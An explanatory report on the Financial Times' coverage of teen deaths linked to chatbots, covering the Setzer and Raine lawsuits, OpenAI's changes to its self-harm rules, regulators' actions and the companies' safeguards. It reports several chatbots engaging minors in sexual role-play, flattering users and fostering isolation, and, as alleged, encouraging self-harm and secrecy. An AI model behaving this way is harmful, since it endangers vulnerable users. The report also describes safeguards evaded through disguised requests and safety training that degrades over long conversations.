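# The Financial Times on chatbot harms, teenagers and AI companion lawsuits

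## What the Financial Times has reported, and the two deaths at its centre

A companion chatbot is one that people build or use for friendship, romance or emotional support rather than for completing tasks. Some companies sell chatbots for that purpose, but some people also come to confide in a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, after first asking it for practical help. Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued the makers of both kinds of product over the deaths of teenagers who had spent months talking to a chatbot. Many of these are wrongful-death suits, which are civil claims that the defendant's fault caused a person's death.

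The Financial Times (FT), the London business daily, has covered the dispute over chatbot harms since 2025. In its reporting, families, their lawyers and some state officials argue that companies give children products designed for emotional attachment without adequate protection. The companies point to the safeguards and age limits they have added. Matthew and Maria Raine brought the best-known suit against OpenAI over the death of their son, which OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused.

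### The coverage, June 2025 to March 2026

The FT's first reporting on the subject was about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *AI chatbots tell users what they want to hear, and that's problematic*, Melissa Heikkilä (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all trying to curb it. The technology site Ars Technica republished the article on 12 June 2025.

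Ten weeks later the Raines sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam. The New York Times and NBC News reported the lawsuit before the FT did, as Hendrix (2025) noted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. By early September the FT was writing about how the deaths might hurt OpenAI's business. The Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users*, which carries no byline on the paper's Chinese site, described a letter from the attorneys-general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, who had the power to hold up OpenAI's planned restructuring. The Associated Press also reported the letter in *Attorney generals warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025), published on 5 September, the day the two officials sent it.

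In October the FT reported, ahead of its competitors, that OpenAI had asked for a list of attendees at Adam Raine's memorial service. The details here are second-hand, from Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case* and from TIME, which both credit the FT. According to Engadget, OpenAI also wanted documents from the service, and the family's lawyers called its behaviour "intentional harassment". Engadget also cited the FT in reporting that the family's amended lawsuit accused OpenAI of weakening its self-harm safeguards before Adam died.

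The FT broke another OpenAI story in March 2026, reporting that the company had shelved a planned erotic chatbot. As before, the story is known through other outlets. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a news-agency report from San Francisco, credits the FT and reports that the company confirmed the decision on Thursday 26 March. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), from The Next Web, dates the FT's report to the day before. Both scoops concern OpenAI's conduct out of public view, in litigation and in product planning.

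The FT's main work on the experiences of users and bereaved families is "Artificial Intimacy", a six-part season of its technology podcast Tech Tonic that ran in February and March 2026. Cristina Criddle, who writes about AI for the FT from San Francisco, presented the season and reported it with the producers Persis Love and Edwin Lane.

The opening episode of *Artificial intimacy* (2026), released on 11 February, was about adults' relationships with chatbots rather than teenagers or harm. Calder (a pseudonym), a Canadian warehouse worker in his fifties, asked ChatGPT about the capacity of a refrigerator. Three months later he had given the chatbot a name and felt he was falling in love. When the intimate sessions became daily, he worried about his marriage and limited them to Tuesdays. He also credited the chatbot with giving him the confidence to publish his writing. A retired professor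 of communication described choosing a "husband" on Replika, a companion app, after her spouse died.

Criddle paired these accounts with an explanation from Giada Pistilli, a philosopher at the French AI company Mistral. Pistilli said that chatbots flatter people and keep asking questions because their makers want engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. OpenAI disputed this and told the podcast that it aimed to be helpful, not to hold people's attention. The series therefore introduced the dispute over chatbot design through adults who mostly valued their chatbots, before it turned to children.

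### What Character.AI is

The episode about teenagers centres on Character.AI, which is less well known than ChatGPT. Former Google engineers founded the company in 2021, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, and launched the app the following year. Users chat with customisable characters, many modelled on figures from films and television. In the 25 February episode of FT Tech Tonic's *Artificial intimacy* (2026), Criddle cites company figures of 20 million monthly users, most of them from Generation Z. ChatGPT had 700 million regular users in September 2025, according to the Financial Times.

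ChatGPT and Character.AI differ more in purpose than in size. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, and an emotional relationship with it tends to grow out of some other use, as Calder's did from one involving a refrigerator. Character.AI sells role-play as entertainment. A user who opens the app to talk to a fictional queen expects her to stay in character and respond with feeling. For its first years, the app offered this to minors as open-ended chat, with no set topic or length. One mother told a US Senate hearing in autumn 2025 that Apple's App Store had rated the app as suitable from age 12 when her son downloaded it.

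### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III lived in Florida with his family, including two brothers about ten years younger. His mother, Megan Garcia, told Criddle that he got his first phone at 12, along with warnings about strangers and pornography, and that she regularly went through the accounts he followed and asked who each person was. He joined Character.AI in about April 2023. That summer he gave up basketball, which he had played since he was about six. His grades slipped and he became withdrawn. Garcia wondered whether this was ordinary adolescence, but she found him a counsellor.

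In February 2024 he was rude to a teacher, and Garcia confiscated his phone. They talked for two hours that evening and agreed that he would apologise. He died by suicide the following week, aged 14. He had the phone with him, and when the police opened it they found Character.AI on the screen.

The conversation was with a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. In the last messages, Setzer promised to come home to her, and the chatbot urged him to do so. Garcia later obtained the logs of earlier conversations. She says they contain months of declarations of love and sexual role-play, often started by the chatbot, and requests that he love nobody else. Setzer wrote in his journals that he wanted to be with the character in her fictional world.

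Nobody in the episode disputes that these exchanges took place, but their effect on him is harder to establish. Garcia believes that the chatbot groomed her son sexually and groomed him towards suicide. The timing is consistent with her view, since he was chatting almost daily from around the time his behaviour changed. It is also consistent with his already being in difficulty and turning to the app more and more, and JURIST notes that he had been struggling with his mental health. We can't tell from the logs how he would have fared without the chatbot.

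Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her lawyer was Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center. She alleged negligence and also asked the court to apply strict liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove negligence or ill intent. Lawyers disagree about the strict liability claim. JURIST quotes John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that strict liability would discourage companies from deploying AI systems that do more good than harm.

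Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the US constitution's First Amendment guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. In January 2026, before a jury could consider causation, the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause. Court documents show that the companies also agreed to settle similar suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas.

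### Aria's account

Criddle interviewed four people for the episode: Garcia, Bergman, Character.AI's chief executive Karandeep Anand, and a teenage user called Aria. For the Raine family's account, the episode includes a recording of Matthew Raine's Senate testimony. Anand took over in June 2025, long after Setzer's death. He told Criddle that the company had since closed open-ended chat to users under 18.

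Aria, who posts on the Character.AI Reddit forum, joined the app at about the same time as Setzer, when she was 13. She liked talking to the Avengers, especially Black Widow. She described herself as very anxious about speaking to people and found it "quite liberating" to have something that listened and never objected. She was soon spending two to four hours a day on the app.

She enjoyed the chatbots at first, but over the months, she said, using them came to feel "more like a chore", and she now calls her use an unhealthy addiction. On a family holiday she made an excuse to stay behind while the others went to the beach, then sat on the sofa with her phone. She avoided her friends and family, and now recognises that this affected her parents, siblings and best friend. The chatbots also made unwanted sexual advances, and her voice shook as she described them.

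This is one person's recollection, and Criddle points out that the app has changed a lot since 2023. Her experience partly supports the account. When she first tested Character.AI, as an adult, every chatbot she tried seemed to turn the conversation sexual. Neither account shows how common this is among teenagers. The episode cites a study in which 19% of US high-school students said that they or someone they know had been romantically involved with a chatbot. Because that figure includes acquaintances, one well-known case in a school could produce many of those answers. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many teenagers have had such a relationship themselves.

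### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, used ChatGPT rather than a companion app. According to his parents' complaint, he began using it for schoolwork in September 2024, and within months he had told it that he feared he was mentally ill and that the thought of suicide calmed him. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025.

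The complaint is unusually specific because it draws on Adam's chat logs. It alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. It also alleges that when he wrote about leaving a sign for his family to find so that somebody would stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

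His parents filed the suit on 26 August 2025 in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and company employees and investors. Bloomberg Government called it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. The parents allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked proper warnings, that OpenAI was negligent, and that these failures caused their son's death. Besides damages, they want the court to order age verification and parental controls, and to make OpenAI delete models and training data built from minors' conversations without appropriate safeguards. They filed the amended complaint that October. MLex's *OpenAI, Altman face amended California complaint over suicide* (2025) lists much the same legal claims, so the family mainly changed its account of what OpenAI had done.

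OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), its filing said that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Both sides' counts could be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help in some messages and discourage a boy from getting it in others.

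The complete transcripts are therefore important. OpenAI (2025) said that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a 17 December update, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision.

At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered the Raine suit coordinated with other suits against OpenAI. Coordination lets one judge handle the issues shared by similar cases from different counties. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine by name. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the Raines, says in its *Case Update* that the coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*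 (2026) counts 13 suits, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. Murphy paused them all until a trial judge is appointed.

The judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026, with four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) described four new private suits in October that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father spoke to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

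Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product, sets a stricter standard than the law governing services. The families reply that OpenAI's deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are the defects.

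## The case against the companies: families, critics and regulators

California law treats a product's design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Raine family's lawyers argue that GPT-4o fails both tests. They say no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a boy's trusted confidant and then encourage him to end his life. They also argue that a safer design was possible, because ChatGPT already refused some other requests outright, including those for copyrighted material.

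Many users like the features that the lawyers call defects: a memory for personal details, a human-sounding manner, ready agreement, offers to keep talking, and availability at any hour. The lawyers say that OpenAI added these features to win users from Google and other rivals, and that Adam's death therefore resulted from the product working as intended. They also say the company could see the danger. Its software rated 23 of Adam's messages as self-harm content with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. Garcia (2025) made a similar case in written testimony to the Senate, objecting to chatbot memory that captures psychiatric profiles of children.

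### The amended Raine complaint

The FT reported on the amended complaint on 22 October 2025, the day the family filed it. Marketing AI Institute's summary of the FT's story, *OpenAI Accused of Weakening Mental Health Safeguards in Wrongful Death Lawsuit*, says the family alleged that OpenAI cut short its safety testing, told its model in May 2024 not to disengage when users discussed self-harm, and loosened the rules again in February 2025. Adam's chats then rose from a few dozen a day to nearly 300.

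The lawyers allege that Sam Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May, and brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May. They say OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The complaint relies on press reports for the one-week figure.

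It also uses test results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% over several rounds of conversation. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before release. Even if they are wrong, the single-question score is weak evidence of how safely the chatbot would respond to a boy who talked to it for months.

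The allegations about the rules rest on OpenAI's own documents. Under its guidelines of July 2022, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the Model Spec, a rulebook for how its models should behave. When users raised mental health, the assistant was now to give them space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, thinks this clashed with another rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm. "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems," he told Ostrovsky (2025) in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*.

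In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. The model was to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The lawyers point out that copyrighted material stayed on the list. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the amendment, argues that the word "imminent" let ChatGPT discuss suicide in detail unless someone was about to die.

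The press summary overstates the change, though, by saying that OpenAI downgraded its ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care. The ban was still in the February 2025 rulebook, as Ostrovsky noted and the complaint acknowledges.

The old rule may also have been less protective than the family suggests. The lawyers read it as forbidding any discussion of suicide, but it defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless isn't asking for such material, and "I can't answer that" would be a poor reply to him. The complaint cites an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT instead respond to any mention of suicidal thoughts by immediately saying it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

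The lawyers have better evidence in the chat logs. They say ChatGPT followed the 2025 guidance step by step in its replies to Adam, by acknowledging his feelings, reassuring him and keeping him talking. In April, when he wrote that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong, it praised his concern for them and offered to help him write them a letter. That reply plainly breaks the rule against encouraging self-harm, and it shows how an instruction to be supportive and stay in the conversation could go wrong.

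Another possible explanation is that long conversations wore down ChatGPT's safety training, in which case it might have failed Adam under the 2022 rule too. On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. The lawyers use this admission as proof of a defect, but they also call it a distraction from the rule changes. They reply that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

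The figures on Adam's use are hard to interpret. According to *News Alert*, he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and 17% of them, or about 50, contained such language. Yet OpenAI's software was flagging only a little over twenty messages a week by then, so the lawyers must be using a much broader measure. The complaint also gives the 300 both as a daily rate and as the number of messages he sent on a single day.

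The rise followed the February change, but Adam had been confiding suicidal thoughts since the previous autumn, and a worsening illness could have produced the same pattern. A new rulebook also affects a chatbot only once the company has trained or instructed it to follow it, so ChatGPT's behaviour may not have changed on the day OpenAI published the document.

### From recklessness to wilfulness

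Edelson told the FT that the amendment took the suit from "a case about recklessness to willfulness", according to Harrison Dupré's Futurism article *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family*. The original complaint had concentrated on the hurried launch, and a company that rushes its tests may not know what it has missed. The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI twice rewrote its rule on suicide to keep people using ChatGPT, which would have been deliberate.

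The change could increase the damages, Ostrovsky reported, but the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. The published rules don't include OpenAI's reasons for telling ChatGPT to stay in the conversation. It may have done so because longer conversations are good for business. It may also have wanted to avoid abandoning a person in crisis, which would fit the accompanying instruction to encourage users to seek support.

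Internal records could help settle the question. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises among users after May 2024, but it makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

### The request for the memorial guest list

Either side can demand such records in discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence. The request that the FT revealed was part of this process and covered videos, photographs and eulogies as well as the guest list. Harrison Dupré could find no explanation from OpenAI, which did not immediately answer questions about the request. In its statement on the amended complaint, the company offered sympathy and listed its safeguards.

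In *OpenAI Asks Grieving Family For Funeral Guest List, Pictures, Videos*, a commentator at the legal news site Above the Law suggested a possible reason for the request. The family claims that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his friends and relatives, so OpenAI might want to contact the people who were close to him. They could perhaps also say whether he was already struggling before he used ChatGPT, as OpenAI maintains. But the commentator doubted that a memorial service was a proper place to look, since OpenAI had other ways to investigate his isolation.

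Engadget reported that the family's lawyers speculated OpenAI would go on to subpoena "everyone in Adam's life". Ostrovsky added that critics of OpenAI's restructuring had accused it of making overly broad demands for information, which some called intimidation. The request may explain why the family sees the company as ruthless, but it is irrelevant to whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

### The FT's opinion article

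A month before the amended complaint, the FT published a broader argument against companion chatbots for children, *AI companions are not your child's friend*. The version on the paper's Chinese site identifies the writer only as a senior ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built Eliza, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and many users were convinced that it felt empathy. Today's chatbots are far more fluent and adapt to each user, so the writer expects the illusion to be stronger. The writer calls the illusion "highly deceptive" and a direct result of how companies design the systems.

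Lonely people turn to companion chatbots, and the writer warns that those who become dependent may lose touch with the people around them, a particular risk for the young. According to the article, the chatbots also have "unconditional positive regard", meaning they always agree with users. This makes them appealing, but it also lets them reinforce misogynistic views or encourage dangerous behaviour. Companies still market them to young people. The writer concludes that the industry cannot regulate itself, and that experts on children's development should guide any product aimed at children.

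The claim that chatbots always agree is too strong. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to seek help, and a chatbot can do harm without agreeing with everything. The writer's evidence that attachment leads to tragedy is also limited. It consists mainly of lawsuits by the Raines, Megan Garcia and the family of Juliana Peralta, who died at 13 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot.

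The writer has better evidence for the design argument from regular conversations with children, some of whom said that AI tools had suggested they rely on their AI companions more than on friends or family. The article is also fair about the attractions. Many of the young people at a Children's AI Summit in 2025 wanted AI to support their mental health, and saw it as a non-judgmental listener for subjects they couldn't raise with anyone they knew.

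The companies argue that people use companions for fantasy and role play, and that policing those conversations would infringe free speech. The writer calls this defence "increasingly shaky" and cites research by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises parents on media. Its researchers posed as children, and some companions responded with sexual comments and role-played violent sexual acts. These findings are a good reason to protect children from the products, but they don't answer the legal question, because offensive speech can still have constitutional protection.

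### The free-speech ruling in the Garcia case

Character.AI had relied on this defence when it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's entire suit. AEI, a Washington think-tank, quotes the company's motion, which argued that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product-liability claims over harmful speech, even where a minor died by suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

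In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) accepted one part of the argument and allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once similarly allowed a beer vendor to challenge a law on behalf of the young men who could not buy its beer. But Character.AI still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. The court said the company needed to explain how the two were alike. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas, and the court wanted to know whether text from a language model does too.

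The court said it was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", which is narrower than the outright rejection Bloomberg Government described. The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue. Character.AI could have raised the argument again later with evidence, but the January 2026 settlement ended the case before the company did so.

The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court was plainly wrong. He says that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real uncertainty is who is speaking. His objection is hard to answer, and a higher court might well have agreed with him.

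The order's treatment of product liability may be more useful to families. The court treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The law firm Winston & Strawn describes the decision as one of the first to consider whether a chatbot is a product. The court also let Garcia pursue Google for allegedly making a component and helping Character.AI distribute a defective product.

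Goldman calls the line between app and expression illusory, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. That difficulty affects some claims more than others. The Raines' complaint that OpenAI flagged hundreds of messages and alerted nobody is about a missing safety feature, while their complaint that ChatGPT was too agreeable is closer to an objection to its words. The Florida order doesn't bind the California judge who will hear their case, so OpenAI can still contest both points.

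### Pressure from state and federal officials

The attorneys-general of California and Delaware could put pressure on OpenAI without proving in court that ChatGPT had caused a death. The Financial Times explained why in its report on their September 2025 letter. OpenAI began as a non-profit based in California and registered in Delaware, so Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings were responsible for holding it to its public mission. The company needed the two attorneys-general's approval to convert a subsidiary so that investors could own conventional shares in it. It was raising $40bn at the time and had already dropped a more ambitious plan after discussions with them.

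Their letter to OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, cited the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, adding that safety had to improve before they would consent. OpenAI announced parental controls that same week. The officials had met its lawyers a few days before sending the letter, but the Raines had sued the week before, so it's hard to say whether the officials or the lawsuit did more to prompt the announcement.

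The FT also reported that 44 attorneys-general had sent a letter to leading AI companies in August. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," they wrote.

In the same month as the letter to Taylor, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. Its orders for information, which the FT's opinion article mentions, went to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, and test for harm to children before and after release. It used a power meant for broad studies, not for enforcing the law against a particular company, but the answers could show whether companies had measured the risks that families accuse them of ignoring.

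By June 2026 OpenAI was preparing for its initial public offering, which its restructuring was meant to make possible. Fortune (2026) reported that several states had by then subpoenaed the company over the safety of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Attorney-general James Uthmeier wants to hold Altman personally liable, and the penalties could run into billions of dollars.

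Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse the company of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, and safeguards that users could easily get around. They treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A mother and her two children made the same accusation in a proposed class action filed in federal court the day before.

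Unlike the families, the states can argue that OpenAI's promises misled parents without having to show that ChatGPT caused any one child's death. But the states coordinated their eight suits and share the same lawyers, and long passages are identical, so the suits are not independent assessments of the evidence.

The families in the private suits still have to show that chatbots caused the harm, and the family of Mathias Habib, in one of the newest suits, may be better placed to do so than the Raines. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, says he had no history of mental-health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. It alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. No court has tested this account. If it is accurate, OpenAI won't be able to use the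 argument it made about Adam Raine, that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT.

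## The companies' case: better safeguards and limits on young users

OpenAI describes the deaths as tragic and rare. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contrasts the "hundreds of millions of safe interactions" people have every day with the much rarer cases that call for caution. OpenAI says its safeguards have improved with each round of work. Character.AI's chief executive makes a similar argument about new technology in general. But a tiny fraction of hundreds of millions can be a lot of people, so the companies' case depends heavily on how well the safeguards work.

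### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its formal answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. The company argued that if anything could be called a cause, it was Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot, according to a passage quoted by Futurism. Its lawyers said he had broken the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. They also pointed to a clause in which users accept that using ChatGPT is "at your sole risk", as reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

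The same day, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to argue such cases with care and respect. It said its answer to the lawsuit included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances" (quoted in PC Gamer) because the court needed the full picture.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). He also said the company had ignored the family's main allegations about the rushed launch and the rewritten rules.

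In its complaint, the family agrees with OpenAI that Adam got past ChatGPT's warnings, and says he did so by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. OpenAI calls that misuse, while the family considers any safeguard defective if a 16-year-old can talk his way past it. "Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in OpenAI's list, because its 2024 rulebook already covered how ChatGPT should respond to people with suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's argument that Adam evaded its safeguards is stronger, since a company can expect a subject to come up without expecting every way around its filters. But OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, so he can't have disguised his intentions very well.

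### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

When Criddle interviewed Karandeep Anand for FT Tech Tonic at the end of 2025, he said that chatbot conversations get harder to keep safe as they get longer, and he didn't blame users. Character.AI had therefore shut down open-ended chat for under-18s, who could still use the app's other entertainment features. Criddle reported that no competitor had done this. Megan Garcia, whose suit the company later agreed to settle, called the decision a big change.

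The ban is blunter than a filter but probably more reliable, because it removes the long conversations. It also takes away the uncritical listener that first drew Aria to the app. The ban only works if the company knows which users are under 18.

Criddle asked why a company would release such a product to teenagers before anyone understood its effects. Anand, who wasn't there at the launch, compared it to Google Search and YouTube, neither of which was perfect on its first day. He said companies release a technology, watch how people use it and quickly add constraints. Much of Character.AI's investment had gone into safety, he said, but it could spend "nowhere close" to what Google or OpenAI could. He said each company would have to decide how safe its product could be, how fast to move and which uses to offer.

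By that reasoning, a company that can't afford to make long chats safe for children shouldn't offer them. Character.AI reached roughly that conclusion about three years after launching its app and well over a year after Sewell Setzer died. Criddle observed that companies tend to add safety features in reaction to problems, sometimes after the damage is done. She also thought the emotional connection felt deeper with chatbots than with earlier technologies because chatbots respond to the user. That weakens Anand's comparison with search, since a 14-year-old doesn't get declarations of love from a bad search result.

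### Why long conversations are a problem for ChatGPT too

OpenAI admitted to a similar weakness in August 2025. In a blog post quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”*, the company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. This weakens one of OpenAI's arguments in court, because directing Adam to help more than 100 times doesn't show that the safeguards worked if good early answers can give way to dangerous later ones.

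OpenAI's first remedy, announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), was to route some conversations to a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The system does this when it detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI said that its reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decides whether to switch models for each message and that the switch is temporary.

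That October, OpenAI (2025) said it would instead send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if users had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, because it could help them more quickly. Speed matters to someone in distress, but OpenAI had justified routing by saying that the slower models were more consistent.

A router that screens for acute distress can also miss a danger that builds gradually. In May 2026 OpenAI described a remedy it calls safety summaries. A model trained for safety work writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. A question that looks innocent today might then get a more careful answer because of what the user wrote last week.

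OpenAI reported that its May updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. These are large gains on deliberately difficult cases, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 40% to 60%, which would leave ChatGPT failing two in five of these tests. OpenAI didn't mention routing in its May and August 2026 accounts of its protections, so it's unclear how much ChatGPT still relies on it.

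### Parental controls and distress alerts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to link their accounts. Once the other person accepts, the parent can switch off voice mode, memory, image generation and the use of the teenager's chats for training, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. The parent can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI alerts them by email, text or phone notification if its systems detect a high-risk situation. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI then tells the parent.

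Experts told Consumer Reports that a teenager could get around the safeguards by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in. Stephen Balkam, who founded the Family Online Safety Institute, called OpenAI's response to public pressure "a kind of retrofitting", which is close to Criddle's point.

The controls are now part of a larger package. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it would automatically apply extra protections to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18. It also promised parents alerts about eating disorders, and those alerts began on 10 September.

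The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* contains the most detailed outside tests and rates the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which helped advise OpenAI on the original parental controls. The institute takes money from industry, including the makers of some products it tests, but says in the assessment that it has complete editorial independence.

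Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parent accounts and posed as teenagers in crisis. The testers were explicit from the first few exchanges, and the sessions lasted from a few minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In separate testing over several weeks, the institute received four alerts. Two came before the August launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. The two after the launch arrived within an hour.

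The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history of worrying conversations than on the severity of any one message. That may be right, but its tests don't rule out other explanations. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the test accounts hadn't been linked that long. Others had but still produced no alerts, though the institute doesn't say how many. The accounts that produced no alerts were also on the free plan, while those that produced them were paid. Whatever the explanation, parents can't count on being alerted to a crisis on the same evening they link accounts.

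The institute also compared ChatGPT's answers before and after the launch, using 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, and from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm. But the share urging teenagers to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute acknowledges that an unrelated change to the underlying model could explain these differences, because it ran the two rounds weeks apart.

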